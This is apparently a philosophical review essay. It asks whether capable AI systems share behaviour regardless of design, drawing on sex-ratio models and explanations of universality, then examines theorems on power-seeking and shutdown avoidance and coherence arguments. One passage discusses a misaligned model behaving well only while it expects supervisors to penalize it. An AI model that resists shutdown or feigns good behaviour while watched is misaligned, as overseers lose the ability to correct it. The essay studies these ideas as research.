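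Equal sex ratios across many species are weaker evidence for the model than their number suggests. About half of a male mammal's sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y because of how sperm form, so mammals would probably produce similar numbers of sons and daughters even if selection on the ratio had stopped long ago. Mammal species also inherited this mechanism from common ancestors, so their equal ratios are not independent evidence. Many wasps provide a better test because a mother can produce a son by leaving an egg unfertilized or a daughter by fertilizing it. Her sex ratio can therefore vary, and in some species it is far from one half.

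### When brothers compete for mates

Fisher's argument assumes that a son competes with males from the whole population. Hamilton saw that the argument can fail when males compete locally, as Taylor and Bulmer recount in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio* (1980). In Hamilton's model, several mated females settle on an isolated patch, such as a single host insect. Their offspring mate with one another on the patch, and then the young females disperse.

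Suppose two mothers settle on a patch and each lays 100 eggs, half of them sons. Count a mother's success as her daughters plus the females her sons mate with. Each mother scores 50 + 50 = 100. If one switches to 30 sons and 70 daughters, the patch has 120 young females and 80 young males. Her sons get 30/80 of the matings, or 45, and her score rises to 115. She gains because her sons compete less with one another and have more females to mate with, including their sisters.

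Having more daughters stops being an advantage at 25 sons. When both mothers lay 25 sons and 75 daughters, each scores 150. If one mother switches to 35 sons, her score falls to about 147, and if she switches to 15, it falls to 145.

For n founding females, let one mother produce a share x of sons while the others produce y. Her score per egg is

(1 − x) + x × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)] / [x + (n − 1)y].

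The stable ratio is the value of y at which she can't do better by choosing a different x. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero and then putting x = y gives (n − 1)/2n.

| Founding females | Predicted share of males |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (in practice, just enough to mate with the daughters) |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.49 |

The sex ratio approaches Fisher's ratio as the number of founders, n, grows. The gap is exactly 1/(2n), so doubling the number of founders halves it. No one has given a comparable rate for AI systems as they become more capable.

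Population structure is thus a relevant variable, and it can make other variables relevant too. Taylor and Bulmer work out the equilibrium for diploid species, in which both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, and for haplodiploid species such as wasps, in which males have only one. In a large, well-mixed population, both kinds should produce equal numbers of sons and daughters. With two founders, the standard haplodiploid result is 3/14, or about 0.21, rather than the diploid 0.25, because inbreeding makes haplodiploid mothers more closely related to their daughters than to their sons. So a biologist who found that the genetic system made no difference in large populations would be wrong to assume the same of small patches.

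The number of founders does not always predict the ratio. In wasps of the genus *Sclerodermus*, groups with several founding females still produce an extreme excess of daughters, although the formula predicts a smaller bias. Proposed explanations include cooperation among the founders and a few females producing most of the sons. Hamilton's article also covers genes on the sex chromosomes. A gene on the Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so it spreads by causing fathers to have more sons, even when males are already common. The ratio therefore depends on which genes control it as well as on how strongly selection acts.

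For sex ratios, all four questions about a class have answers. The members are populations in which ordinary genes influence the sex of offspring and males compete widely for mates. They share equal total investment in sons and daughters. The sex ratio depends on the resources needed to raise a son relative to a daughter, the structure of the population and the location of the controlling genes, but not on the mechanism of sex determination or the distribution of matings among males.

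### Lange's objections and McKenna's replies

Lange's *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015) criticizes Batterman and Rice's account of why minimal models explain, and McKenna's *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends it.

Lange first objects that if the lattice gas explains how water flows because the two belong to the same class, then water should equally explain how the lattice gas flows. But scientists do not explain simple models by appealing to messy real systems. McKenna answers that Batterman and Rice are trying to explain why many different systems behave alike. The lattice gas is one more of these systems, and the demonstration that their differences don't matter explains why they behave alike.

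This answers Lange, but it gives the model a smaller role. McKenna accepts that a minimal model explains nothing on its own. Once someone has shown which systems form the class, a scientist can study whichever member is most convenient. The universality reply about AI assumed that a model can explain the behavior of any system in its class. On McKenna's view, an expected-utility maximizer could at most be a convenient member to study, and something else would have to explain why neural networks behave like it.

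Lange also argues that the account is itself an explanation by common features, the kind it was meant to replace, because every member of a universality class has the property of flowing to a particular fixed point. McKenna replies that Batterman and Rice never denied that members have features in common, only that those features explain the behavior by themselves. Flowing to the same fixed point matters only because of what the averaging procedure shows about the other details, and citing it does not settle how accurate a model must be. The reply preserves the account's literal claim, but Lange's point still has force. Saying that systems belong to the same class is a poor explanation of why they behave alike unless someone can say what puts them there.

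Lange's remaining objection is that if a symmetry explains how a fluid flows, the explanation is not incomplete just because we can ask where the symmetry came from. McKenna answers that without asking such further questions, we could not tell whether the lattice gas resembles water by coincidence. We could use it to compute flows, but we wouldn't know how far to trust it.

McKenna is right to ask whether the other details matter, since that is how one rules out coincidence. But ruling out coincidence doesn't require explaining why the systems share the features that do matter. We can explain why Hamilton's wasps lay mostly daughters without knowing why the species came to mate on small patches. For AI, the origin of a shared feature becomes important when we want to predict how systems not yet built will behave. If today's models plan in a certain way because companies copy each other's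 training methods, a company with new methods might build a model that plans differently.

### Dependence, generality and causes

Povich defends a common features account with an everyday example. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly round. To explain this, we need to know that color is irrelevant, but not why, and there may be no good answer to why such different things are all round. If we had to explain every feature before using it to explain something else, we would never finish. Povich adds that renormalization shows that details are irrelevant without showing why. Similarly, we can know that the cerebellum appears to be irrelevant to consciousness, although it contains more neurons than the cerebral cortex, without knowing why.

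On Povich's account, a model explains a behavior by correctly representing what the behavior depends on. We should be able to use the model to work out what would have happened if those things had been different. On this view, renormalization is a method for finding them. The account also deals with Lange's asymmetry. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, rather than the reverse, because the shadow depends on the pole. Similarly, a fluid's symmetry explains its flow because the flow depends on the symmetry.

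Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, defends a similar view against Batterman. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, set two conditions for an explanation. The facts cited must let us infer the behavior, and the explanation must show how the behavior would change if those facts were different. Renormalization meets both, because it shows that a change in dimension, symmetry or the range of the forces would move a system into another class. Hamilton's formula does too. When n rises from 2 to 10, the predicted share of males rises from 0.25 to 0.45.

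For practical purposes, the two camps are closer than they sound. A formula that contains n but not the mechanism of sex determination shows both what the ratio depends on and what it doesn't. Povich, Saatsi and Reutlinger also require an explanation to state the dependence, and a claim about AI should do the same. The claim that architecture does not matter would be much more useful if it also said what does matter, and by how much.

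In *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, Franklin (2018) asks whether the physics shows as much as philosophers assume. Franklin imagines a traveler in a country where the youngest child in every family sleeps with their head lower than their feet. One family says this will make the child taller, another says it will make the child cleverer, and a third says it keeps the child's head cool. Even if each answer is correct, the traveler doesn't know why all the families do the same thing. Similarly, deriving the same exponent separately for a magnet and a fluid would not explain why they share it.

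Franklin thinks that averaging over blocks of arrows does not explain why fluids and magnets share the same exponents. The arrows represent a magnet, so the procedure shows which details of that magnet are irrelevant. Kadanoff showed, for instance, that the exponents do not depend on how strongly arrows interact with their next-nearest neighbors compared with their nearest ones. But this result covers only variation within a model of magnets, and treating the model as a fluid as well would assume universality instead of explaining it. The arrows can be translated into empty and occupied sites in a gas, but Franklin observes that renormalization does not supply this translation and that the translation doesn't extend to every universality class.

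Franklin thinks that a more abstract version of renormalization succeeds. It starts from a general energy function for any system with a given dimension and symmetry, and shows that any terms added to distinguish particular systems are irrelevant at the critical point. Even this version has gaps, because physicists generally can't write down the terms that distinguish one fluid from another. Franklin finds some reassurance in crossover, in which a material shifts from one class's behavior to another's as it nears its critical temperature. Physicists have traced such shifts to particular terms in the energy function, so these terms can represent real differences between materials. In *Universality Reduced* (2019), Franklin argues that the key assumption, scale invariance, can be explained in lower-level terms, but that we should keep the higher-level explanation as well.

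Philosophers also dispute whether these explanations are causal. Batterman and Reutlinger say that renormalization explanations are not. Sullivan, in *Universality Caused*, replies that ignoring causal details doesn't make an explanation non-causal, and gives an example from evolution. Golden moles and marsupial moles are not closely related, but both are blind and have similar fur and claws. Sullivan calls them a "phenotypic universality class". An explanation of their resemblance leaves out most of each lineage's history but still cites a shared cause, such as a similar habitat.

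The mole example is useful for thinking about AI, even if the dispute about causation is not. The two mole lineages have something in common that is partly outside the animals themselves. Two AI systems might likewise behave alike because they face similar problems, whatever their internal designs have in common.

### Rice on optimality models

Fisher's model is what biologists call an optimality model, which predicts a trait by working out which available option does best given certain tradeoffs and constraints. Rice has argued in later work that such models can explain a trait without describing the causal process that produced it. They often assume an infinite population and perfect inheritance, and Rice doubts that their accurate parts can be separated from their inaccurate ones. Rice makes the same argument about idealization in general, because a false assumption may run through a whole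 model, and then the model's success can't always be credited to a true part that would remain without the false ones.

Rice has extended the account to patterns that span several scales, such as flocking. In a standard model of a flock, each particle steers toward the average heading of its neighbors, with some random error, and large groups end up moving together. Rice also finds it plausible that models in econophysics, which use highly idealized traders to explain stable patterns in markets, work as minimal models. If so, minimal models can include idealized agents. But these models describe the behavior of a whole market or flock, while the AI claim usually concerns what a single agent will do.

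If Rice is right, defenders of expected-utility theory can't claim that the maximizer is accurate in the respects that matter unless they can say which respects those are.

### What capable AI systems would have to share

None of these works argues that capable AI systems form a universality class, but they suggest what such an argument would need. On any of these accounts, it would have to identify a feature that the systems share once irrelevant details are set aside. That feature can't be coherence or power-seeking, since it is supposed to explain them.

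One candidate is planning, meaning that a system predicts the outcomes of its options and uses those predictions to choose among them. An idealized agent plans by definition, and networks with different architectures could all plan. Researchers could test for planning by changing what an action leads to and seeing whether the system's choice changes. But planning alone doesn't determine a system's goals or how far ahead it plans, so it explains at most part of the system's behavior.

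The environment can't be a sufficient explanation either. Money, computing power and continued operation help with many tasks, just as strong claws help any animal that burrows in loose soil, but a thermostat operates in the same world and doesn't accumulate resources.

The sex-ratio model suggests a third candidate, the pressure that training exerts. Training resembles selection in that it changes a system toward whatever scores well, and different architectures may reach the same behavior by different routes. Fisher's model includes the process that pushes the population toward its equilibrium, whereas the usual theory starts with a finished expected-utility maximizer and leaves out training. To match Fisher's model, a defender would need a model of training that shows why, and under what conditions, it produces something like a maximizer.

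Hamilton's wasps show how much could depend on those conditions. A mother on a patch with two founders does best by laying three daughters for every son, though Fisher's argument alone would suggest equal numbers. Stronger selection would hold the proportion of sons closer to one quarter. Similarly, suppose that developers score a system only on what happens within a short task. Power that would be useful only later does not raise its score, and better optimization might make it ignore such power more reliably. The length of the task would then act somewhat like the number of founders, and greater capability alone would not turn the system into a power-seeker. Whether training works this way is an empirical question, since a system may also carry habits from one task into situations its training never covered.

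Franklin's objection is probably the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Researchers who vary the number of layers in a transformer and find no change in its preferences have learned something about transformers, but they haven't shown that a network of another design would have the same preferences, let alone that an idealized agent belongs in the same class as either. To show that, they need a description that covers all of these systems and makes clear that architecture is irrelevant. Biologists studying sex ratios had such a description in the expected number of grandchildren, which they can calculate for a wasp or a deer.

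An analogy does not provide such a description. Rodriguez holds that even in physics the explanation combines physical and formal analogies, which have to support each other. Expected utility easily provides a formal analogy, because any sequence of actions maximizes some utility function. For example, a system that only twitches maximizes a utility function that rewards twitching. We can infer something about power from the description only when it limits which utility functions, or which goals, a system is likely to have.

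## Theorems on power-seeking in agents with different goals

The theorems on power-seeking fix a range of possible goals in advance and count how many favor each option. They give the most exact description so far of a candidate class of AI agents that behave alike.

The idea behind these theorems comes from Omohundro's essay on AI drives and from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called his 2012 version instrumental convergence. Bostrom argued that things such as survival and resources make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that these are two claims. Something can help with nearly all of a person's goals without that person pursuing it by every available means. For example, most people could use more money, but few would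 rob a bank to get it.

### Counting rankings

Suppose an agent has two options. The first leads to outcome A, and the second lets it choose later between B and C. If the agent never ranks two outcomes equally, it can rank the three in six possible ways.

| Ranking, best first | Better option |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | First |
| A, C, B | First |
| B, A, C | Second |
| B, C, A | Second |
| C, A, B | Second |
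| C, B, A | Second |

The second option is better under four of the six rankings, whatever the outcomes are, because each of the three outcomes comes first in two rankings and the second option keeps two of them open. If the second option keeps k outcomes open, it is better under k/(k + 1) of the rankings, which is 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine.

To predict the agent's choice from this share, we need to know how likely each ranking is. If all six are equally likely, the agent takes the second option two times in three. But suppose a developer trains the agent to rank A first, and this works nine times in ten. Then the agent takes the first option at least nine times in ten, however many outcomes the second keeps open.

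### Power and symmetry between states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved much more general results of this kind. The results concern Markov decision processes, which consist of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads from each state. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward over time, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t and the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1.

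They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the highest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the state the agent starts in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. POWER is therefore roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent could expect from s onward if its goal were drawn from that distribution.

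Suppose the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there gets the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. With k such states, the average is k/(k + 1), the same as the share of rankings. The two are equal because the average of the best of k rewards equals the chance that one more random reward falls below all k.

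The symmetry is between the futures that each action leaves open. One action's futures contain a copy of another's if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future of the other action into one of its own. In the three-outcome example, swapping A with B turns "end in A" into "end in B", which is possible if B and C are kept open. The same swap turns any reward function that favors A into one that favors keeping B and C open. Turner and colleagues use "orbit" for the full set of reward functions that can be made by reassigning the same rewards among the states. When they write that "most" reward functions favor an action, they mean that within every orbit at least as many favor it as favor the alternative.

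One result holds for every discount rate but requires a symmetry that few environments have. Another applies much more widely, but only to agents that maximize long-run average reward. Such agents tend to go where they have more options for long-run behavior. Shutdown leaves only one, so if the agent could instead stay in any of several other states, most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favor escaping a nearby ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual scoring.

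None of this is true by definition, since the better move can lead to the state with less POWER. In one small environment from the same paper, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. With random rewards, going northeast is still better two times in three, because going north is a detour for most reward functions.

### Decision rules that do not optimize

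Real agents are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-maker here is a function that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of each choice. It is retargetable from a small set of outcomes to a larger one if, whenever a setting makes it favor the small set, some reshuffling of that setting makes it favor the larger one.

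If n reshufflings do this and never produce the same setting twice, every setting that favors the small set has n counterparts that favor the larger one. Therefore, at least n/(n + 1) of the settings in each orbit favor the larger set or are neutral.

Many rules besides maximizing qualify. The next table gives the probability of ending in B or C for several of them, when the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

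| Rule | A is worth 10 | A is worth 5 | A is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Usually take better outcomes, with random errors (Boltzmann rule) | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 (satisficing) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pick at random among all three | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Always take A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

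Every row except the last averages two-thirds. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options has the tendency. The stubborn rule in the last row lacks it because changing the utilities never moves it away from A. The satisficing rule shows how weak "most" can be, since it never favors A but is neutral in four of the six possible assignments of utilities.

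This is the closest any of these theorems comes to being independent of architecture. The proof refers only to how choices change when the goal changes, so a transformer and a hand-written search program count as the same if they respond to goals in the same way. Architecture drops out much as mass drops out of the equation for a pendulum, without any averaging over small-scale detail. The theorem does not establish whether a given network responds to goals in this way.

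The class includes both a perfect maximizer and an agent that picks at random. The random agent ends in B or C more often only because there are two of them. It does not seek power in the sense of keeping options open because they are useful. The theorem therefore places the idealized agent in a class with cruder decision-makers, as the universality reply requires, but it proves only that they share a statistical preference for larger sets.

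Turner and Tadepalli use the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge to illustrate how more capable training algorithms can be easier to retarget. An early algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, whatever rewards the game offered elsewhere, so changing the rewards could not retarget it. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which holds a sword, but its agent stays in the first room, which holds a key. The key must then be worth more than the sword, so swapping their values would make the agent leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because developers want algorithms that can learn many different tasks.

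What the theorem implies also depends on whether a rule is retargetable over actions or over outcomes. At the start of the game the player has five possible actions. Suppose only climbing down the ladder avoids death. A rule that takes the action with the highest immediate reward is retargetable over actions. For about four-fifths of the possible reward assignments, it will choose a different action and the player will die. A rule that chooses by where the player ends up is retargetable over outcomes, and it will take the ladder for most reward assignments.

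### From reward functions to trained agents

A trained agent may not pursue the reward that its developers used in training, but its goals are not drawn at random from all possible goals either. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for both facts in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that the agent learns some goal and represent it as a reward function. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal.

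They then consider a state that the agent never visited in training, where one action shuts it down. The proof goes as follows:

1. Rewards for unvisited states made no difference during training, so swapping two of them turns one training-compatible goal into another.
2. Suppose that some goal favors shutdown. Take a state that the agent could reach and keep returning to, and swap its reward with that of the shutdown state. The agent could collect the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the same reward many times in the other state, so it now does better by staying on.
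3. If there are n such states, every goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

The discount rate determines which states count. If an agent can reach a state in d steps and then remain there, the state counts when γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ) is greater than 1. This includes states up to 22 steps away when γ = 0.9 and up to 459 steps away when γ = 0.99. An agent that cares less about the distant future has fewer alternatives to shutdown that are worth the wait, which fits Carlsmith's view that power-seeking requires a long enough time horizon.

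Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge that they assume a lot. They assume finitely many states, no negative rewards, and an agent that cannot return from the new state to any state it visited in training. They also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set.

That last assumption is the hardest to accept, and their own example counts against it. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. If its goal had been drawn at random from all those that training left open, the rewards it attached to the new levels would have been arbitrary, and we would have had no reason to expect it to run to the end. Instead, it carried over one simple goal that had worked before. Training left many goals open in principle but made some far more likely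 than others.

Training could also make power-seeking goals more likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a capable model with misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalize bad behavior. The good behavior would earn high rewards, so training would reinforce the misaligned goals behind it. If this is right, counting all goals as equally likely underestimates the danger. However, the argument assumes a model that already has such goals and can predict its supervisors, and only evidence about real training can establish how often that happens.

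### What is in the class and what it depends on

This class consists of decision-making procedures, including training processes, that can be redirected from smaller sets of outcomes to larger ones by changing their goals. The tendency they share exists only across many goals. An agent that ranks A first takes A every time, much as one mother can have only sons in a population where the sexes are equally common.

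The proofs show that the content of the goal does not matter, provided that every reassignment of rewards counts equally. The rule for acting on the goal does not matter either, within the broad family that Turner and Tadepalli describe. The results do depend on how many outcomes each option leaves open, how the theorist divides the world into outcomes, how much the agent values the future, whether it can reach the outcomes, and which goals it is likely to have.

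The theorems establish independence from goals under a symmetry that training need not respect. In the Ising model, a magnetic field breaks the symmetry between up and down, and in a cold enough magnet even a weak field determines which way most of the arrows point. Training resembles the field, since developers use it to make some goals more likely than others. The distribution of goals that training produces is therefore a relevant variable, and no theorem about equal counts can determine it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions in an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones.

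### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad bases a critique on this point, which he calls designer neutrality. In his example, an agent that meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values favor one of the three bad options, but that is no reason to expect an agent with even modest moral understanding to harm her.

The same objection applies to an earlier model. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine an agent that moves resources among the regions of a universe. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will strip that region of resources whenever they would produce more value elsewhere. Thorstad replies that designers choose how much weight the agent gives to the region where people live, and could make that weight large.

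The best answer is that developers cannot write such a weight directly into a neural network. They can only influence its goals through training, which may fail in ways that are hard to detect. Christian Tarsney reconstructs the usual argument this way in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The argument requires only that developers cannot be very confident, before releasing an agent, that they have removed a default tendency. Tarsney does not endorse the claim that such confidence is hard to achieve, and the theorems don't establish it. But if the claim is true, Thorstad's example of the old lady is less reassuring, since we would not know whether the agent resembled a decent person.

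Thorstad's most original objection concerns how outcomes are counted. In the three-outcome example, suppose A is shutdown and B and C are two ways of staying on, so B or C ranks first in two-thirds of the rankings. If we replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a closed network of states in which the agent only counts sheep, the proportion can change. If Dreamland has ten states and the agent can settle in any of them, ten of the twelve possible endings are harmless, and B or C ranks first in only one-sixth of the rankings.

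Defenders of the theorems could accept that most agents would choose to enter Dreamland, but then developers have an easy way to make agents safe. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all ten states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it makes the count depend on how agents evaluate outcomes, which the theorems were supposed to leave open.

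I think the second answer is right and that a defender can accept it. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defines a convergent strategy as one that is best for most compactly describable goals, rather than for most assignments of numbers to states. Few simple goals depend on whether a sheep is the hundredth or the hundred-and-first, but a great many depend on whether the world contains a finished bridge. Adding states to Dreamland therefore changes little under this definition. The drawback is that the conclusion now rests on a judgment about which goals are simple or likely, and no longer follows from symmetry alone.

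Thorstad also questions how much would follow even if most agents did avoid shutdown, since an agent could prefer to keep its options open without wanting to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues connect the two by conjecturing, without proof, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. A related objection is that agents capable of taking over the world would think in richer ways than these simple models of reward allow. Turner and Tadepalli's extension partly answers this objection, because its result does not depend on how an agent makes decisions. But if richer thinking includes moral reasons, those reasons will favor some outcomes over others, and the symmetry fails again.

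### When power predicts behavior

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* argues that even an agent with random desires tends to leave less up to chance and to preserve its present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping options open, but argues that disempowering humans might close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. By contrast, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent need not protect its current goals.

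Gallow also worries that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then power is useful by definition and the claim is uninteresting. Tarsney replies with definitions that do not mention the agent's own ends. Each position an agent could be in makes certain lotteries available, where a lottery assigns a probability to every possible outcome. One position gives more power than another if it makes available all of the other's lotteries and some more.

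Tarsney then considers agents that maximize expected utility and whose utilities are random in a broad sense, with no outcome favored in advance. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands the available lotteries in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. It will also accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach that position. This is a good answer to Gallow, because a willingness to accept risk for power does not follow from the meaning of "power".

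But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will do. The proof uses an example that can be shown with four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each.

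| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The two agents want different kinds of power. Nothing in the example favors any outcome in advance, so the distribution of goals matters even when the symmetry holds. A theorist would need to know both what an agent's goals are about and how demanding they are.

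The problem largely disappears when an agent has a chance at absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind could do better, whatever its goals. Tarsney expects the theory to predict less about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and give up other things they value. Even absolute power need not come at anyone else's expense. If everyone in a group of friends would accept anyone's choice of pizza, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way.

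Tarsney leaves open how often random agents would take a risky chance at power, but this can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose an agent can either accept an outcome whose utility is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or make a bid for power that succeeds with probability p. If the bid succeeds, the agent chooses the best of k other outcomes, whose utilities are random in the same way. If it fails, the agent gets a utility of 0. The share of agents that make the bid is p × k/(k + 1), which is roughly p when k is large. About a tenth of agents would then make a bid with a 10% chance of success, rising to about nine-tenths for a 90% chance.

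A universality claim needs a rate like this, which describes how behavior converges as agents become more likely to succeed. The rate is also sensitive to training. If training makes the outcome on offer as good, by the agent's own goals, as the best of ten random ones, the share of agents that would make the bid falls to about p^10, or only about 35% at a 90% chance of success.

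## Theorems that infer coherence or a world model from competence

The power-seeking theorems assume an agent that already has a goal and a way of acting on it. Other arguments assume only that a system performs well, and conclude that any sufficiently competent system must have a certain structure, whatever its design. If one of these arguments is sound, capable AI systems share that structure, and we can know this without looking inside them. The older arguments are about coherence, and the newer ones are mostly about knowledge of the world.

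### Money pumps and the utility theorem

The tea drinker who pays for three swaps and gets the original drink back has fallen for what philosophers call a money pump. A money pump works on an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent starts with A, pays $1 each to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and ends up $3 poorer. A trader could repeat this until the agent had no money left, so philosophers infer that a competent agent would not have such preferences.

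Money pumps are supposed to justify the assumptions of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries like those in Tarsney's argument, and it assumes four things:

1. **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity:** an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
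3. **Continuity:** if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
4. **Independence:** if the agent prefers L to M, it still does when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery.

The theorem shows that we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We set the utility of the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any middling outcome and some gamble on the best and worst. If that gamble has a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7.

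This result applies to agents of any architecture, but it doesn't start from competence. An agent maximizes expected utility if and only if it satisfies the four assumptions, so to show that capable AI systems maximize expected utility, one has to argue that they satisfy those assumptions.

The simple money pump gives them less support than it seems to. Suppose the cyclic agent knows which offers are coming and knows that refusing one ends the trading. It can foresee that if it swaps C for B, it will then swap B for A, so it would end up giving up C for A and paying 2. Since it prefers C to A, it refuses and keeps C, having paid 1 for something it preferred to what it had. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents that look ahead, but these need further assumptions about how those agents reason.

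### Utility over histories and incomplete preferences

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to coherence arguments by pointing out that any system, even one that only twitches, maximizes some utility function. For any policy, we can assign a utility of 1 to every complete history the policy could produce and 0 to every other history. By this standard, the victim of the money pump also maximizes expected utility.

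Defenders can reply that they mean utility functions over final outcomes or resources. An agent that cares only about what it ends up with wastes money if it pays 3 to keep A. This restriction makes the claim testable again, but it assumes something about what AI systems care about that doesn't follow from competence. An assistant that refuses to lie, even when a lie would produce the best outcome, cares about how things happen and may still be very good at its job.

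The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales object to the inference from avoiding losses to maximizing utility. The inference is easiest to resist for completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo may have no preference, and may still have none if the Lisbon job paid €100 a year more. This isn't indifference, because someone who valued the two jobs exactly equally would prefer Lisbon once it paid more.

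Let A be one job, B the other, and A− the first job with slightly lower pay. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. A trader could offer B in exchange for A, and then A− in exchange for B. The agent has no objection to either swap, but if it makes both, it has exchanged A for A−, which it likes less.

One rule prevents this: never choose anything worse than an option already turned down.

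| Agent has | Offer | Turned down earlier | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Nothing | Accept or refuse |
| B | A− | A | Refuse only, since A− is worse than A |
| B | A− | Nothing | Accept or refuse |

The agent in the second row keeps B, so the pump fails. The agent needs memory because the last two rows contain the same offer and differ only in what happened before. The rule also stops the cyclic agent after one swap, because B is worse than the A it has already given up. Avoiding sure losses therefore doesn't require complete preferences, and in this example it doesn't require transitive ones either.

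John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in 2023 that an agent with incomplete preferences can still miss gains. Such an agent resembles a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose two offers are equally likely. One would give the first member 10 and take 1 from the second, and the other would do the reverse. The member who would lose vetoes either offer, so neither member gains anything. If they had agreed in advance to accept either offer, each would have gained 4.5 on average. An agent that makes this agreement acts as though it maximizes the sum of its members' utilities.

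This is a good reason to expect some pressure toward complete preferences, and AI Impacts concluded roughly the same about coherence in general. But the pressure depends on whether the agent expects such offers and can commit itself beforehand. Thornley has proposed deliberately giving agents incomplete preferences, by training them to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown. If such agents proved useful and stable, they would be capable systems outside the expected-utility maximizer's class.

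### Selection theorems and the argument from generality

Wentworth's program of selection theorems, which dates from 2021, aims to prove which kinds of agents would survive selection by evolution, markets or training across a wide range of environments, rather than which kinds are rational.

For example, suppose some gamblers have a 60% chance of winning every even-money bet, and each always stakes a fixed fraction of their wealth, though the fraction differs between gamblers. Staking everything maximizes expected wealth, but one loss ruins the gambler. Staking half makes wealth shrink by about 3% per bet in the long run, while staking a fifth makes it grow by about 2%, the fastest possible rate. After enough rounds, those who stake a fifth will almost certainly have nearly all the money. They act as though they maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, whatever their actual reasons.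 Like Fisher's model of sex ratios, this argument includes the process that produces the behavior.

The good regulator theorem of 1970 proves, under strong assumptions, that a controller which makes its environment as predictable as possible must act deterministically. Under the theorem's definition, the controller's policy counts as a model, even if it takes the same action in every state. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, this is much weaker than what the theorem is supposed to show, which is that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it.

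Two forum essays argue that generality forces a system to contain an inner optimizer, a process that searches for actions that score well on some measure. *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* gives the example of a network trained on a thousand games with different rules. The network could memorize separate tricks for each game, but at some point it would take less memory to learn a general procedure for working out how to win.

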